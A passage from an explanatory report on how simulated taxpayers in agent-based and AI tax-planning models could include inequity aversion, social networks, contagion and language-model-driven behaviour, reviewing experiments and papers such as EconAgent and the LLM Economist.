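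The highest earner would still not give any coins away. If it hands one coin to another agent, the gap between those two shrinks by 2 and the gaps to the other N − 2 agents shrink by 1 each, for a total of N. The agent gains β × N/(N − 1) but loses the coin, so it gives only if β is greater than (N − 1)/N. This threshold is 0.5 for two people, 0.75 for four and 0.99 for a hundred. In a large simulated economy, agents with these preferences would practically never give money away, even if they strongly disliked inequality.

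These preferences have more effect on support for taxes. Suppose the government takes 10% of each agent's coins and shares out the revenue equally. A selfish agent with 16.5 coins would oppose the tax, because it would pay 1.65 and get back 1.58. But the tax also shrinks every gap in coins between agents by 10%, which is worth 0.165 to this agent if it has α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, more than twice what it loses in coins. With these preferences, three of the four agents would favour the tax instead of two, provided that nobody worked less because of it.

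### Why fair-minded people can behave selfishly

In an ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, but responders often reject low offers, and most proposers offer 40 to 50%. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a responder rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), which is a quarter of the money for α = 0.5 and a third for α = 1.

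Other experiments seem to show the opposite. In public-good games, each player decides how much to put into a common pot that benefits the whole group. Across the experiments Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73% of 1,042 participants contributed nothing in the last round. But in a separate experiment by Fehr and Simon Gächter, where players could pay to punish each other, about 80% contributed everything they had in the last round.

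The formula can account for both results with the same people. Without punishment, one selfish player may be enough to stop all contributions, because the others hate being exploited. Everyone may keep contributing if punishment is possible and at least one player cares strongly about inequality. In competitive markets, even people who strongly dislike inequality accept unequal deals, because if they refuse, someone else will take the deal.

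A simulated market with selfish agents can look realistic even if real traders care about fairness. The omission would become apparent only when the rules change, for example when people can punish those who don't contribute.

Fehr and Schmidt assumed a particular mix of people to check whether one population could produce all these results. In this mix, α was 0, 0.5 and 1 for 30% each and 4 for the remaining 10%, an average of 0.85. The value of β was 0 for 30%, 0.25 for another 30% and 0.6 for 40%, an average of about 0.32. A β of 0.6 is large enough for someone to share with one other person, but not in a group of four.

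### Training agents to dislike inequality

The formula applies to a single set of payoffs, whereas learning agents earn rewards at different moments. If a program compared rewards step by step, an agent would look rich at the moment it ate an apple and no richer than the others one step later. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, therefore compared running totals in which old rewards fade:

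e_j(t) = γλ × e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t)

Here r is the reward agent j gets at step t, and γλ is a number below 1 that sets how quickly past rewards fade. At every step, each agent receives its own reward minus the two Fehr-Schmidt penalties, which are calculated from the gaps between the agents' running totals of these rewards.

Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. These values can't be compared with the ones from experiments on people, because an agent incurs the penalty again at each step until the gap has faded. If γλ were 0.9 and only one agent ate an apple, its penalties for being ahead would add up to ten times β, so a β of 0.05 would cancel half the value of the apple.

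The team tested groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if some agents leave it to clean a polluted water source, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and an area picked bare never recovers. Agents in both games could fine each other, which reduced the sender's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Ordinary learning agents did badly in both games.

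Aversion to being ahead worked well in Cleanup. Two of the five agents regularly cleaned, and the group collected many more apples. But nearly all the agents needed to have this preference, because selfish ones could easily exploit the rest. Aversion to being behind didn't help in Cleanup, but it helped a lot in Harvest, where it was enough for one agent in five to have it. That agent fined the others when they picked too much. The group lost huge amounts to fines, as groups of people do in similar experiments.

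When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties for inequality, the benefit disappeared. They conclude that inequity aversion works as an early warning. An agent that picks the last apples in an area might not lose reward for hundreds of steps, which makes it hard to learn that the picking caused the loss, but the penalty for getting ahead of others arrives immediately.

These results should make a modeller cautious about adding inequity aversion to a tax simulation in the hope of making agents more cooperative. An agent that dislikes having less than others gains from anything that makes richer agents poorer. In the four-agent example, the lowest earner would give up one coin to destroy slightly more than nine of the highest earner's. Building a house in a narrow passage could do similar damage at a smaller loss to the builder, and the human players in the AI Economist experiment did block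 each other.

### Caring about others without seeing their rewards

Hughes and colleagues let every agent see the others' running totals, but people rarely know exactly what others earn or how much they enjoy it. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, removed this information. Each agent learns from experience to predict its own rewards, then applies the same prediction to what it sees others do to estimate how well off it would be in their place. It puts these estimates into a standard formula such as Fehr-Schmidt. During training, the agents still have access to one another's observations and actions.

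In Escape Room, one of three games, some agents have to pull a lever, losing 1 point each, so that others can leave and earn 10. Selfish agents never learned to pull it. The best agents with estimated rewards reached the highest possible total, 17 for a group of five, but the same agents pulled the lever and lost points every time.

In a version of Cleanup, agents that saw the true rewards and valued the others' success collected the most apples, about 1,530, but the two poorest of the five did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest ate nothing. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards collected about 12% less, and each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. They also did better than inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues think this is because past rewards make an agent that has just eaten look far ahead of one that is cleaning,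 even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner. The estimated rewards included a forecast of what each agent would earn next. In the third game, a version of Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards produced the most.

The method has two limits that would matter in Gather-and-Build. First, when agents could see only a 15-by-15 window of the map, the forecasts became misleading and cooperation between inequity-averse agents collapsed. Agents in Gather-and-Build see even less, only 11 by 11 cells. Second, the method works best when the same event is worth the same to everyone, but in Gather-and-Build one agent earns twice as much per house as another. An agent that has only ever earned 22.2 coins per house would probably assume that its neighbour earned the same, and so misjudge who is ahead.

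### What social preferences do to the best tax

The last column of the earlier table shows how these preferences affect taxation. When the highest earner gains a coin, the other three fall further behind and together lose 0.5 in utility. The highest earner has no reason to take this loss into account, since its β covers only its own dislike of being ahead. Economists call such a side effect an externality, and the standard remedy is to tax the activity that causes it. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman treat inequality aversion this way in *Inequality Aversion, Externalities, and Pareto-Efficient Income Taxation*. When the lowest earner gains a coin, the others gain 0.25 in utility, which is an argument for subsidising the lowest earner's work.

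The same pattern appears with realistic incomes. *Inequality Aversion and Marginal Income Taxation* (Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2016) reports simulations based on the 2013 US distribution of disposable income. With Fehr-Schmidt preferences, the best marginal tax rates rose steadily with income, from large negative rates at the bottom to large positive ones at the top.

A similar model by Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels, in which people compare themselves with the average, gave tax rates close to zero for everyone. An extra dollar raises the average by the same amount whoever earns it, so its effect on others gives no reason to tax the rich at a higher rate than the poor. A higher average hurts people below it but pleases inequity-averse people above it, and these effects can largely cancel out.

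Economists developed both models to explain much the same experiments, so a modeller who picks one for convenience may largely determine the tax the planner learns. In the 2023 paper, Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman examined both models, along with preferences for a low Gini index and for a high minimum income. They found that such preferences can substantially raise marginal tax rates, including those at the top, but that the effects differ greatly between types.

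Boskin and Sheshinski (1976), in *Optimal Income Redistribution When Individual Welfare Depends Upon Relative Income*, showed that the usual upper limit on taxes may also disappear if well-being depends partly on how one's consumption compares with other people's. In a standard model, no sensible government goes above the rate at which people start to work so much less that revenue falls, because a lower rate would raise more money and leave taxpayers better off. When people compare themselves with others, lowering the incomes of the rich benefits everyone else directly, even if the government collects less.

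### Whether a planner should count envy

Destroying wealth can therefore raise total utility, which many people find objectionable. If the government destroys one of the highest earner's coins when α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the highest earner loses 0.75 and the other three gain 0.5 between them, so total utility falls. If α were 1, the three would gain 1 and the total would rise, although nobody had received anything. Total utility would also rise on average with the mix of people that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, because the average α of 0.85 is greater than 1 minus the average β.

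One response is to accept the result, because envy is unpleasant for those who feel it, and a government that ignores it is deciding for its citizens which of their feelings matter. Economists call a planner welfarist if it judges policies only by people's utility, including any they gain or lose by comparing themselves with others.

The opposite view is that someone's resentment gives them no claim on another person's income. A planner can then predict behaviour using people's actual preferences but leave the comparisons out when it measures welfare. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2014), in *Paternalism against Veblen*, study optimal taxes under a planner that does not respect preferences for social comparison. A compromise would be to count β, which covers concern for the poor, and ignore α, which covers resentment of the rich. But α also covers the reaction of people who are behind because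 somebody cheated or exploited them, which the formula can't separate from envy.

In a simulation, the agents' rewards and the planner's goal are separate formulas, so the modeller has to decide whether envy counts in the planner's goal. If a modeller gave the Gather-and-Build agents an α but left the planner's goal as equality times productivity, envy would influence how the agents worked but would not count as a harm. If the planner instead maximised the sum of the agents' utilities multiplied by equality, inequality would count twice, once through the agents' envy and once through the equality term.

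### How strong the preferences are

Fehr and Schmidt chose their mix of α and β by hand to match typical results from ultimatum games. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, criticised the way they used it. Many different mixes are compatible with ultimatum game data, which leaves room to choose one that fits the other games. Fehr and Schmidt also switched to a simpler mix in three later papers, with 60% selfish people and 40% who have α = 2 and β = 0.6. Binmore and Shaked argue that the data don't support the claims made for this particular theory, though they do not deny that social preferences exist. They also point out that after about ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, around 90% of players act selfishly.

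Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, answered the criticism before it appeared in print. They said they had never claimed to have estimated a unique mix of selfish and fair people, and that in 1999 they had called their test "rather crude". They simplified the mix because the later games were too hard to solve with four types of people, and used the same simplified mix in all three papers. They also argue that an incomplete theory can still be useful. For example, theirs predicts that promising workers a voluntary bonus afterwards works better than paying them a generous wage in advance, whatever the mix, and this is what happened in their experiments.

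The reply defends the theory convincingly, but it doesn't help someone who needs numbers for a simulation. The ultimatum offers of the most generous 40% show only that their β is above 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt set it to 0.6, which is also the lowest value that works in their explanation of the experiment with punishment, where each dollar contributed returned 40 cents to every member of the group. A value of 0.55 would have fitted the ultimatum data equally well but would not have worked in that explanation. Setting β to 0.8 would also have fitted, but it would make agents in a four-person economy give coins away.

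Better estimates come from *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population* (Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest, 2008), which ran games over 10 euros with 1,263 members of an internet panel that represents the Dutch population. Some played the ultimatum game, in which responders stated in advance which of eight possible splits they would accept. Others played a dictator game, in which the second player has to accept whatever the first one gives. Proposers in the ultimatum game also stated how likely they thought each offer was to be accepted, because even a selfish proposer will make a fair offer if they expect low ones to be rejected.

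About 43% of responders rejected offers that were too generous to them as well as offers that were too low. Only a little over half would have accepted the full 10 euros. This suggests a strong dislike of being ahead, although rejecting generous offers rarely lost responders any money, since proposers hardly ever made them.

Bellemare and colleagues found that people differed widely in how much they minded having less, and that each further euro of disadvantage bothered them less than the one before, so no single α describes the population. The straight-line formula with Fehr and Schmidt's average α matched their estimates for small gaps but not for large ones. The dislike of having more was roughly proportional to the gap, as in the formula. This dislike was weaker among young and highly educated people, whose average was very close to Fehr and Schmidt's value. That value comes mainly from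 experiments with students, so it understates how much the general population dislikes having more.

Proposers' beliefs about acceptance rates mattered. The team's estimates from the ultimatum game predicted behaviour in the dictator game quite accurately. When the team instead assumed that proposers knew the true acceptance rates, the model predicted that 67% of dictators would give nothing, which was far too many. A modeller who infers preferences from behaviour alone can easily mistake caution for generosity, or the reverse.

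It is also unclear how well a person's coefficients carry over from one game to another. In *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2006) had the same people play four different games. The model had predictive power for the group as a whole, but tests that followed individuals could give markedly different results. This matters less for a simulation that needs only a realistic spread of preferences than for one meant to predict who will change their behaviour.

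### From the laboratory to hours of work

Some evidence suggests that people compare incomes at work. Fehr and Schmidt cite research by Andrew Clark and Andrew Oswald, who calculated an expected income for each of about 10,000 people in Britain, given their characteristics. Among people with the same actual income, those with a higher expected income were less satisfied with their jobs. Truman Bewley and other economists found that firms avoid cutting wages in a recession because they fear that workers will consider it unfair and lose morale. But these findings are about job satisfaction and morale, and neither shows that people work longer or shorter hours because of what others earn.

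There are good reasons to doubt that laboratory coefficients apply to labour supply. Experiment participants start as equals and receive their roles at random, so an equal split is the obvious standard of fairness. A worker may feel no discomfort about earning more than a colleague who works half as many hours, but the formula includes only money and would treat this gap like any other. Workers also compare themselves with particular colleagues, neighbours or friends, while the formula compares everyone with everyone. Gaps in real incomes are also thousands of times larger than 10 euros.

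Competition may weaken fairness further. In *Equity Aversion*, Fershtman, Gneezy and List added competition over resources to dictator and trust games with 240 participants and found that existing models of fairness could not explain the results.

Data on hours alone can't determine β. Under the earlier formula for hours of work, a worker who is ahead of everyone and has a β of 0.25 works exactly as much as a selfish worker who finds work a third more unpleasant. Both also respond the same way to a tax change. A modeller who fits a simulation to observed hours could therefore give the agents almost any β and compensate by adjusting how much they dislike work.

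The two kinds of worker would behave differently only if other people's incomes changed. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, the value of an extra coin depends on how many people are ahead and behind, not on the size of the gaps, so if the highest earner's pay doubled, nobody else would work more or less. The Dutch estimates imply that a wider gap would weaken the motive to catch up, so people further down would work slightly less. To find out which is right, a modeller would need data on workers whose own pay stayed the same while the pay of the people they compare themselves with rose.

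## Communication, norms and contagion between agents

Agents can influence one another without caring what others get. A selfish taxpayer whose neighbour cheats and gets away with it learns something about the risk of getting caught, and may start to cheat too. Korobow, Johnson and Axtell (2007) simulated taxpayers with neighbours in *An agent-based model of tax compliance with social networks*. Under the same enforcement, agents that took their neighbours' payoffs into account paid less of the tax they owed than agents that did not.

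*Income Tax Evasion Dynamics* (2011) treats direct interaction outside markets as the essential feature of an agent-based model. Gather-and-Build has very little of it.

### The channels in Gather-and-Build

The agents affect each other only through the open market, the shared map and the common tax system. In the market, an agent sees past prices and how many offers the others have posted at each price, but not who posted them. It also sees the incomes from the previous tax period, again without names.

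The agents can't copy one another, but their training has a similar effect. Zheng and colleagues trained a single neural network to make decisions for all the agents, so anything it learns from one agent's experience is immediately available to the others. In real economies, a trick for avoiding tax spreads from person to person, and many people never hear of it.

Several channels that matter in real economies are missing:

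| Missing channel | How it could change the response to a tax |
|---|---|
| Families | Partners share income, so a tax on one partner's pay can change the other's hours. |
| Employers | Firms limit the choice of hours, and if they report wages to the tax office, employees can hide less. |
| Unions | Workers who bargain together may recover part of a tax rise through higher wages. |
| Voting | Taxpayers can remove a government whose taxes they dislike. |
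| Reputation | Traders can refuse to deal with someone who has cheated before. |
| Social networks | People hear from friends how likely an audit is and how others avoid a tax. |

None of these requires altruism or envy.

### Adding votes and a common language

Laboratory experiments suggest that talking matters a great deal. *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching* (Dizaji, 2024) cites work by Marco Janssen, Elinor Ostrom and colleagues on groups sharing a limited resource. Letting people pay to punish each other helped only if they could also communicate. The paper also cites research suggesting that being able to talk at all matters more than what people say, perhaps because talking builds trust or creates social pressure.

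Dizaji added voting and a simple form of communication to the AI Economist. His version has six agents and four materials. Wood and stone make a red house, and iron and soil make a blue one. Building in pairs pays more than building alone but takes more labour. Agents can vote by ranking the four materials, and the government spends tax revenue on making materials more plentiful. Under the "Full-Libertarian" system, each agent's taxes go to the materials it ranks highest. Under a mixed system, the government combines everyone's rankings into one. Under the "Full-Utilitarian" system, the government decides without a vote.

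To build together, two agents must use the same letters for the two materials they need. Each agent starts with its own letters. If a pair's letters match, they build the house and earn a large reward. If not, the program corrects one letter and gives them a small reward. Dizaji measures language alignment as the average number of matching letters across all pairs, up to four. Because the program makes every correction, the agents do not invent a language, and alignment mainly shows how often they chose to try building together.

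In a second version, three agents are teachers and three are students. The teachers know which materials make a house but can't build one, while the students can build but don't know the materials. Here the program corrects the students' letters until they match the teachers'.

Alignment rose fastest under the Full-Utilitarian system in both versions. Dizaji suggests that agents without a vote may have relied more on the only other way to coordinate. With teaching, all students eventually used the teachers' letters under every system. With communication alone, the agents never reached full alignment and built no houses together.

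Dizaji also estimates how averse the agents were to inequality, a preference he did not build into them. He searched for the values of α (aversion to being behind, from 0 to 5) and β (aversion to being ahead, from 0 to 1) that best fit the Fehr-Schmidt formula to the rewards recorded during training. With teaching, both coefficients were higher when alignment was higher. With communication alone, β was lower when alignment was higher, and α showed almost no relationship with alignment. He nevertheless sees some evidence that a common language makes agents more averse to being ahead.

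The coefficients can't support this conclusion. The agents' training rewarded only their own coins and labour, so they had no reason to dislike inequality. The fitted values describe how rewards happened to vary with the gaps between agents. The search also excluded negative values, which would indicate a taste for being ahead.

Dizaji calls the results tentative. He ran each combination of settings only once, and the agents in the communication version rarely tried to build together. In a later paper on the same family of models, *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, Dizaji (2024) describes validation against real-world data as an important next step.

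### How one link can tip the total

A bank run shows how selfish people can end up acting together. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) gives figures for Silicon Valley Bank, a US bank that collapsed in March 2023. It had $173.1 billion in deposits, $13 billion in liquid assets such as cash, and $174 billion in long-term assets. If a forced sale of the long-term assets brought in 85 cents on the dollar, the bank would have $160.9 billion in total, or 93 cents per dollar of deposits. The first customers to withdraw would get all their money, and the last would get nothing. An uninsured depositor should therefore withdraw if the others do and otherwise stay.

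Suppose ten depositors form a chain in which each knows only the people next to them. Depositor 1 hears bad news and withdraws. Everyone else withdraws once at least half of their contacts have done so. Depositor 2 has two contacts, one of whom has withdrawn, so depositor 2 withdraws. Depositor 3 follows, and the run continues to the end of the chain.

| Situation | Number who withdraw |
|---|---|
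| Everyone after depositor 1 has a threshold of 50% | 10 |
| Depositor 3 has a threshold of 60% | 2 |
| Depositor 3 has a threshold of 60%, and depositors 1 and 10 know each other | 10 |
| Everyone after depositor 1 has a threshold of 50%, and depositors 3 and 8 know each other | 2 |

Making depositor 3 slightly more patient stops the run, although it raises the average threshold by only about one percentage point. Adding a link between depositors 1 and 10 restarts the run from the other end. Depositor 10 now has two contacts, one of whom has withdrawn, and the run travels back along the chain until both of depositor 3's neighbours have withdrawn. But a new link can also stop the run if it connects depositor 3 to depositor 8, who has not withdrawn, because then only one of depositor 3's three contacts has withdrawn.

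The same arithmetic applies to tax evasion if people start evading once enough of their contacts do. Revenue could then hold up through several small tax rises and drop sharply after the next one. A planner that had experienced only the earlier rises would have no warning of the drop.

### A bank run with language-model depositors

Rajan and Ruaño simulated three banks with 50 depositors each. Two represent SVB and First Republic, US banks that failed in 2023, and the third is a safer regional bank. In every round, a language model receives a description of each depositor's situation, including the bank's finances, whether the deposit is insured, how many people withdrew in the last round and what the depositor's contacts posted online. It then decides whether the depositor withdraws or stays, and can write a post for the contacts to read.

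A few depositors have a very large number of contacts, a pattern the team based on Twitter posts about SVB from March 2023. "Bridges" connect the banks through shared customers or contacts between their customers. The team set the share of bridges at 5% between SVB and First Republic and at 0.1% between SVB and the regional bank. With 50 depositors per bank, 0.1% means practically no bridges. Bad news about SVB can also directly raise the risk of failure at the other banks, which the team calls spillover.

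In the main run with the language model, SVB failed after customers had withdrawn 30% of deposits and First Republic after 40%. The regional bank lost 6% and survived. Withdrawal rates were 81.3% for uninsured depositors and 34.5% for insured ones. Both rates are higher than the 30% of deposits that left SVB, so they presumably include attempts that the simulation blocked by capping withdrawals in each round.

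The team also ran 245 combinations of settings 20 times each, for a total of 4,900 runs. Switching the channels on and off shows how they combine:

| Active channels | First Republic failures in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Spillover only | 1 |
| Contacts within banks only | 1 |
| Bridges only | 4 |
| Bridges and contacts within banks | 13 |
| All three | 17 |

*Calculated from the failure rates in Rajan and Ruaño.*

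Bridges and contacts are much more dangerous together than separately, because bridges carry panic to the second bank and well-connected customers then spread it there. The evidence on spillover is weaker. Rajan and Ruaño report a sharp tipping point at a spillover rate of about 0.10, above which First Republic usually fails. But with bridges and contacts at their calibrated values, First Republic failed in 13 of 20 runs without any spillover, and the increase to 17 with spillover could easily be chance.

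The team checked the language model against a laboratory experiment in which people chose between a fragile bank with high returns and a safer one with lower returns. As the fragile bank became more vulnerable, the model chose the safer bank and withdrew early more often, as people did, though its choices varied less than theirs. The team also replaced the language model with a simple formula combining the bank's finances, social signals and recent withdrawals. The banks failed in the same order and the tipping point was about the same, so these results do not depend on the language model.

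A comparison with a standard theory of bank runs is less successful. Rajan and Ruaño state that the theory predicts withdrawals by over 99% of SVB's depositors. But in their version of the theory, depositors withdraw when their signal of the bank's health is below 0.251, and Rajan and Ruaño set SVB's health at 0.93. They assume only small errors in the signals, so hardly anyone would withdraw.

The match with the events of 2023 is also less impressive than it looks, because the team largely built in the order of failures by scripting part of SVB's decline and giving the regional bank better finances and weaker links. In the printed instructions, the team also told the language model that a depositor is more likely to withdraw if many neighbours are worried, which is the contagion the study is about. The main results with the language model come from a single run, and it is unclear from the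 paper whether the 4,900 runs used the model at all. The study is therefore more useful for showing how different kinds of links combine than for estimating the risk to a particular bank.

### Tax compliance among contacts

Economic models of tax evasion usually start with a selfish taxpayer who weighs the tax saved against the chance of an audit and the fine. Llacer, Miguel and colleagues (2013), in *An Agent-Based Model of Tax Compliance*, tested this assumption in 1,920 simulations calibrated for Spain. Purely rational agents evaded far more tax than is plausible. Adding social influence and a personal commitment to paying produced more plausible levels, but only under some enforcement conditions.

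Social influence improved compliance when enforcement was weak or moderate, but not when it was strict. But in the model by Korobow and colleagues, information about neighbours lowered compliance. Contacts can spread honesty as well as cheating, so a modeller who adds a social network can't know in advance whether revenue will rise or fall. Andrei, Comer and Koehler (2013) found in *An Agent-based Model of Network Effects on Tax Compliance and Evasion* that the shape of the network also significantly changed how many agents complied.

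Surveys can narrow the choices. For *RAND's Interdisciplinary Behavioral and Social Science Agent-Based Model of Income Tax Evasion* (2019), Vardavas, Katkar and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample about the fairness of taxes and the influence of people they know, then used the answers to set behavioural parameters in their simulation. But people may not know how much their friends influence them, and observing their behaviour raises a different problem.

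### Influence or similarity

People tend to choose contacts who resemble them, so friends may behave alike without influencing each other. Suppose half of all taxpayers are self-employed and 40% of them evade, while only 5% of employees do. Everyone knows only people in their own group and ignores what others do. On average, 36% of an evader's contacts evade, compared with 19% of an honest taxpayer's contacts. A modeller who ignored occupation would mistake this difference for strong peer influence.

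Mistaking similarity between contacts for contagion can mislead audit policy. If evasion spreads between contacts, auditing one person can also change the behaviour of people who were never audited, which won't happen if contacts are merely similar. Comparing only people with the same occupation helps to distinguish the two, but friends may also share attitudes to risk that tax records don't show. Timing doesn't settle the question either, since a rumour of inspections can change a whole street's behaviour at once.

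A randomised experiment can separate influence from similarity. *Compliance Behavior in Networks* (Drago, Mengel and Traxler, 2019) uses one on Austrian television licence fees, which cost about 230 euros a year. The agency that collects the fees randomly assigned more than 50,000 suspected evaders to receive a letter or no letter. Some letters only asked why the household had not registered a television or radio, while others also threatened an inspection. Because the letters were assigned at random, differences in who received which letter could not reflect differences between neighbourhoods.

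Drago and colleagues then looked at households outside the experiment in small municipalities, treating homes within 50 metres of each other as linked. One additional threatening letter in a network made each evader outside the experiment 7 percentage points more likely to start paying, and one additional letter without a threat raised the likelihood by 5 points. In total, the letters affected these households about as much as the households that received them, so communication between neighbours roughly doubled the letters' impact. When the team assigned households to random networks within the same municipality, the effect disappeared.

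Neighbours could not see the letters or who paid, so they must have talked. Letters could also affect neighbours when the recipients did not start paying. Drago and colleagues conclude that news about the risk of inspection was crucial, although other households' behaviour also played some role. A simulation in which agents only copy the share of their contacts who pay would therefore miss an important part of the mechanism, even if it matched the total.

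Other experiments confirm that enforcement letters also affect people who don't receive them. In *Firm Networks and Tax Compliance*, Almunia, Henning and colleagues (2025) sent letters to Ugandan firms whose value-added tax reports did not match those of their trading partners. Sellers corrected their reports even when only the buyers had received letters. Gather-and-Build could not reproduce this, because its traders don't know whom they trade with.

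The experiments suggest different ways for a tax agency to distribute its letters. In Austria, the effect on other households was smaller when neighbours received the same kind of letter. Cruces, Tortarolo and Vazquez-Bare (2025), in *Design of Partial Population Experiments with an Application to Spillovers*, found that where a high proportion of taxpayers received letters about property tax, the letters improved compliance among people who had not received one. The two studies measure concentration differently, so their results do not necessarily conflict, but a simulator calibrated on one could be a poor guide in the other setting.

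Even a well-measured effect may not carry over to income tax or to a large city. A survey by Drago and colleagues found that people in urban apartment buildings seldom talked to their neighbours, despite living close to them. To measure influence on income tax, researchers would need individual tax records, which privacy law protects. *An Evolutionary Game Model for Understanding Fraud in Consumption Taxes* (2021) therefore describes cooperation with tax authorities as essential. With those records, a modeller could simulate the letters sent in a real experiment and check whether agents that received none responded as strongly as real people who received none.

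## Whether language models can supply the missing behaviour

A modeller who wants simulated taxpayers to make mistakes, resent inequality and listen to their neighbours needs a formula for each behaviour and numbers to put in it. Language models may offer a shortcut. Their training text includes many people's explanations of why they turned down a job, put off saving or felt cheated, so a model that can continue such text might also produce the choices that people make. The modeller gives the language model a persona, a memory and a description of the agent's finances, then asks it for a decision.

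Unlike a fixed rule, an agent run by a language model can respond to a tax that nobody has tried, because the modeller only has to describe the tax. But the response is useful only if it resembles that of real taxpayers, and researchers have begun to check this against human data.

### One decision, step by step

Li, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *EconAgent*, used GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to make decisions for 100 households over 20 simulated years. Each step is one month:

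1. The program writes a description of the household. In one example, Adam Mills is a 40-year-old professional athlete in New York in February 2001. He can expect to earn $84,144.58 this month. Last month he spent $49,825.69, paid $28,216.98 in tax and received $6,351.29 from redistribution. He has $12,456.42 in savings. The description also lists the tax brackets, the price of goods and the interest rate.
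2. The program adds a memory of the previous month. Once a quarter, it also asks the model to reflect on how the markets have changed.
3. The model returns two numbers between 0 and 1, one for Adam's willingness to work and one for the share of his savings and income he wants to spend.
4. The program treats the first number as a probability. If it is 0.8, Adam has an 80% chance of working the full month and otherwise earns nothing. He can't choose to work fewer hours.
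5. The program collects taxes, shares out the revenue equally and lets households buy goods in random order until none are left. Wages and prices rise if demand exceeded supply and fall if it was lower. The new figures go into next month's description.

The description given to the model interprets the figures as well as listing them. In the example, Adam's expected pay has decreased "due to the deflation of the labor market". Judging by the tax he paid last month, his pay fell by only about $3. A real athlete would hardly notice this, but the wording suggests a slump.

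### From simulated subjects to a simulated tax planner

Economists first used language models to replace the participants in experiments. John Horton called these simulated subjects "homo silicus" in a 2023 paper. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) summarises findings by Horton and others that the models weighed money against fairness and rejected unfair proposals, as people do. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) concluded that GPT-4 largely could. A survey, *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (2023), describes agents that cooperated more when their prompt called them altruistic and less when it called them self-interested. Writing such a prompt is much easier than estimating the inequity-aversion parameters α and β, but the modeller doesn't know how much altruism the word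 "altruistic" adds.

EconAgent extended the idea to a whole economy. In its simulation, unemployment mostly stayed between 2% and 12%, and inflation stayed between -5% and 5% after the third year. With older rule-based agents, inflation sometimes exceeded 20%. With agents trained by reinforcement learning, as in the AI Economist, unemployment was about 46%. The language-model economy also reproduced the Phillips curve (wages grew more slowly when unemployment was high) and Okun's law (output growth was lower when unemployment rose).

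EconAgent calculates output as the number of people at work times 168 hours a month, so output has to fall when unemployment rises, whatever the agents decide. Its match with Okun's law is therefore not evidence about the agents' behaviour. The Phillips curve is better evidence, because the rule-based agents produced the opposite relationship. Li and colleagues explain that the language-model agents spent less when unemployment was high.

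To simulate the pandemic, the team also added a sentence to every prompt from March 2020 onwards saying that the government had declared a national emergency over COVID-19. Unemployment jumped, as it did in reality. But GPT-3.5's training text included accounts of the layoffs of 2020, so the model may have reproduced a known outcome. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their agents still need to respond more realistically to subtle changes in policy, which a tax designer would want them to do.

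The *LLM Economist* (2025) adds a planner that is also a language model. Both the planner and the 100 workers use Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Each worker has a skill level drawn from a distribution fitted to 2023 census data and chooses to work anywhere from 0 to 100 hours a week. One worker persona is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who works more than 60 hours a week and sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. The planner receives summaries of incomes and utilities, along with the best tax schedule so far, and can change each rate by up to 20 percentage points per tax year.

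The personas have only a limited influence on the workers' behaviour. In one version, workers maximise a standard utility function of money and effort, much like the agents in Gather-and-Build. In the other, the program subtracts a penalty from utility if the language model judges that someone with the worker's persona would be dissatisfied with the tax. One entrepreneur counts as satisfied because he keeps 68% of his next dollar, above his target of 65%. The prompts also include advice on how to raise utility. In one example, cutting hours has lowered the worker's utility, so the prompt says the worker needs to work more. A worker that follows such advice is trying to maximise a formula, as a reinforcement-learning agent would.

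The detailed results contradict the abstract's claim that the planner improves welfare relative to the Saez formula. With seven tax brackets, the planner's schedule scored 93% higher on social welfare than actual US rates, while the schedule labelled "Saez" scored 114% higher than those rates. The "Saez" schedule also scored higher than the planner's with three brackets and fully rational workers. However, the team built both "Saez" schedules by starting from the planner's solution and improving it. So the planner found a good schedule, but not the best one nearby.

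In a further experiment, the workers elected the planner. In a group of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. This resembles real majority politics, but the team did not compare the workers' votes or their choices of hours with human data. The simulated incomes match the US distribution because the team fitted the workers' skills to it.

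### Similar groups, different individuals

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large human experiment with language models as the players. Each player repeatedly chose either to cooperate with all their neighbours in a network or to defect against all of them. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, and two defectors earned nothing. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 10 points and the cooperator earned nothing. The researchers called the choices "green" and "brown" in the prompts so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game.

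The team tried nine open-weight models, which cooperated at very different rates, and continued with the one closest to the human average, a version of Llama 4. Cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as it does among people. The team used a regular grid of 625 players with four neighbours each and an uneven network of 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours. In half the runs, the program randomly changed the connections every round.

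| Network | People: average cooperation | People: spread | Agents: average cooperation | Agents: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Uneven, fixed | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Grid, changing | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Uneven, changing | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

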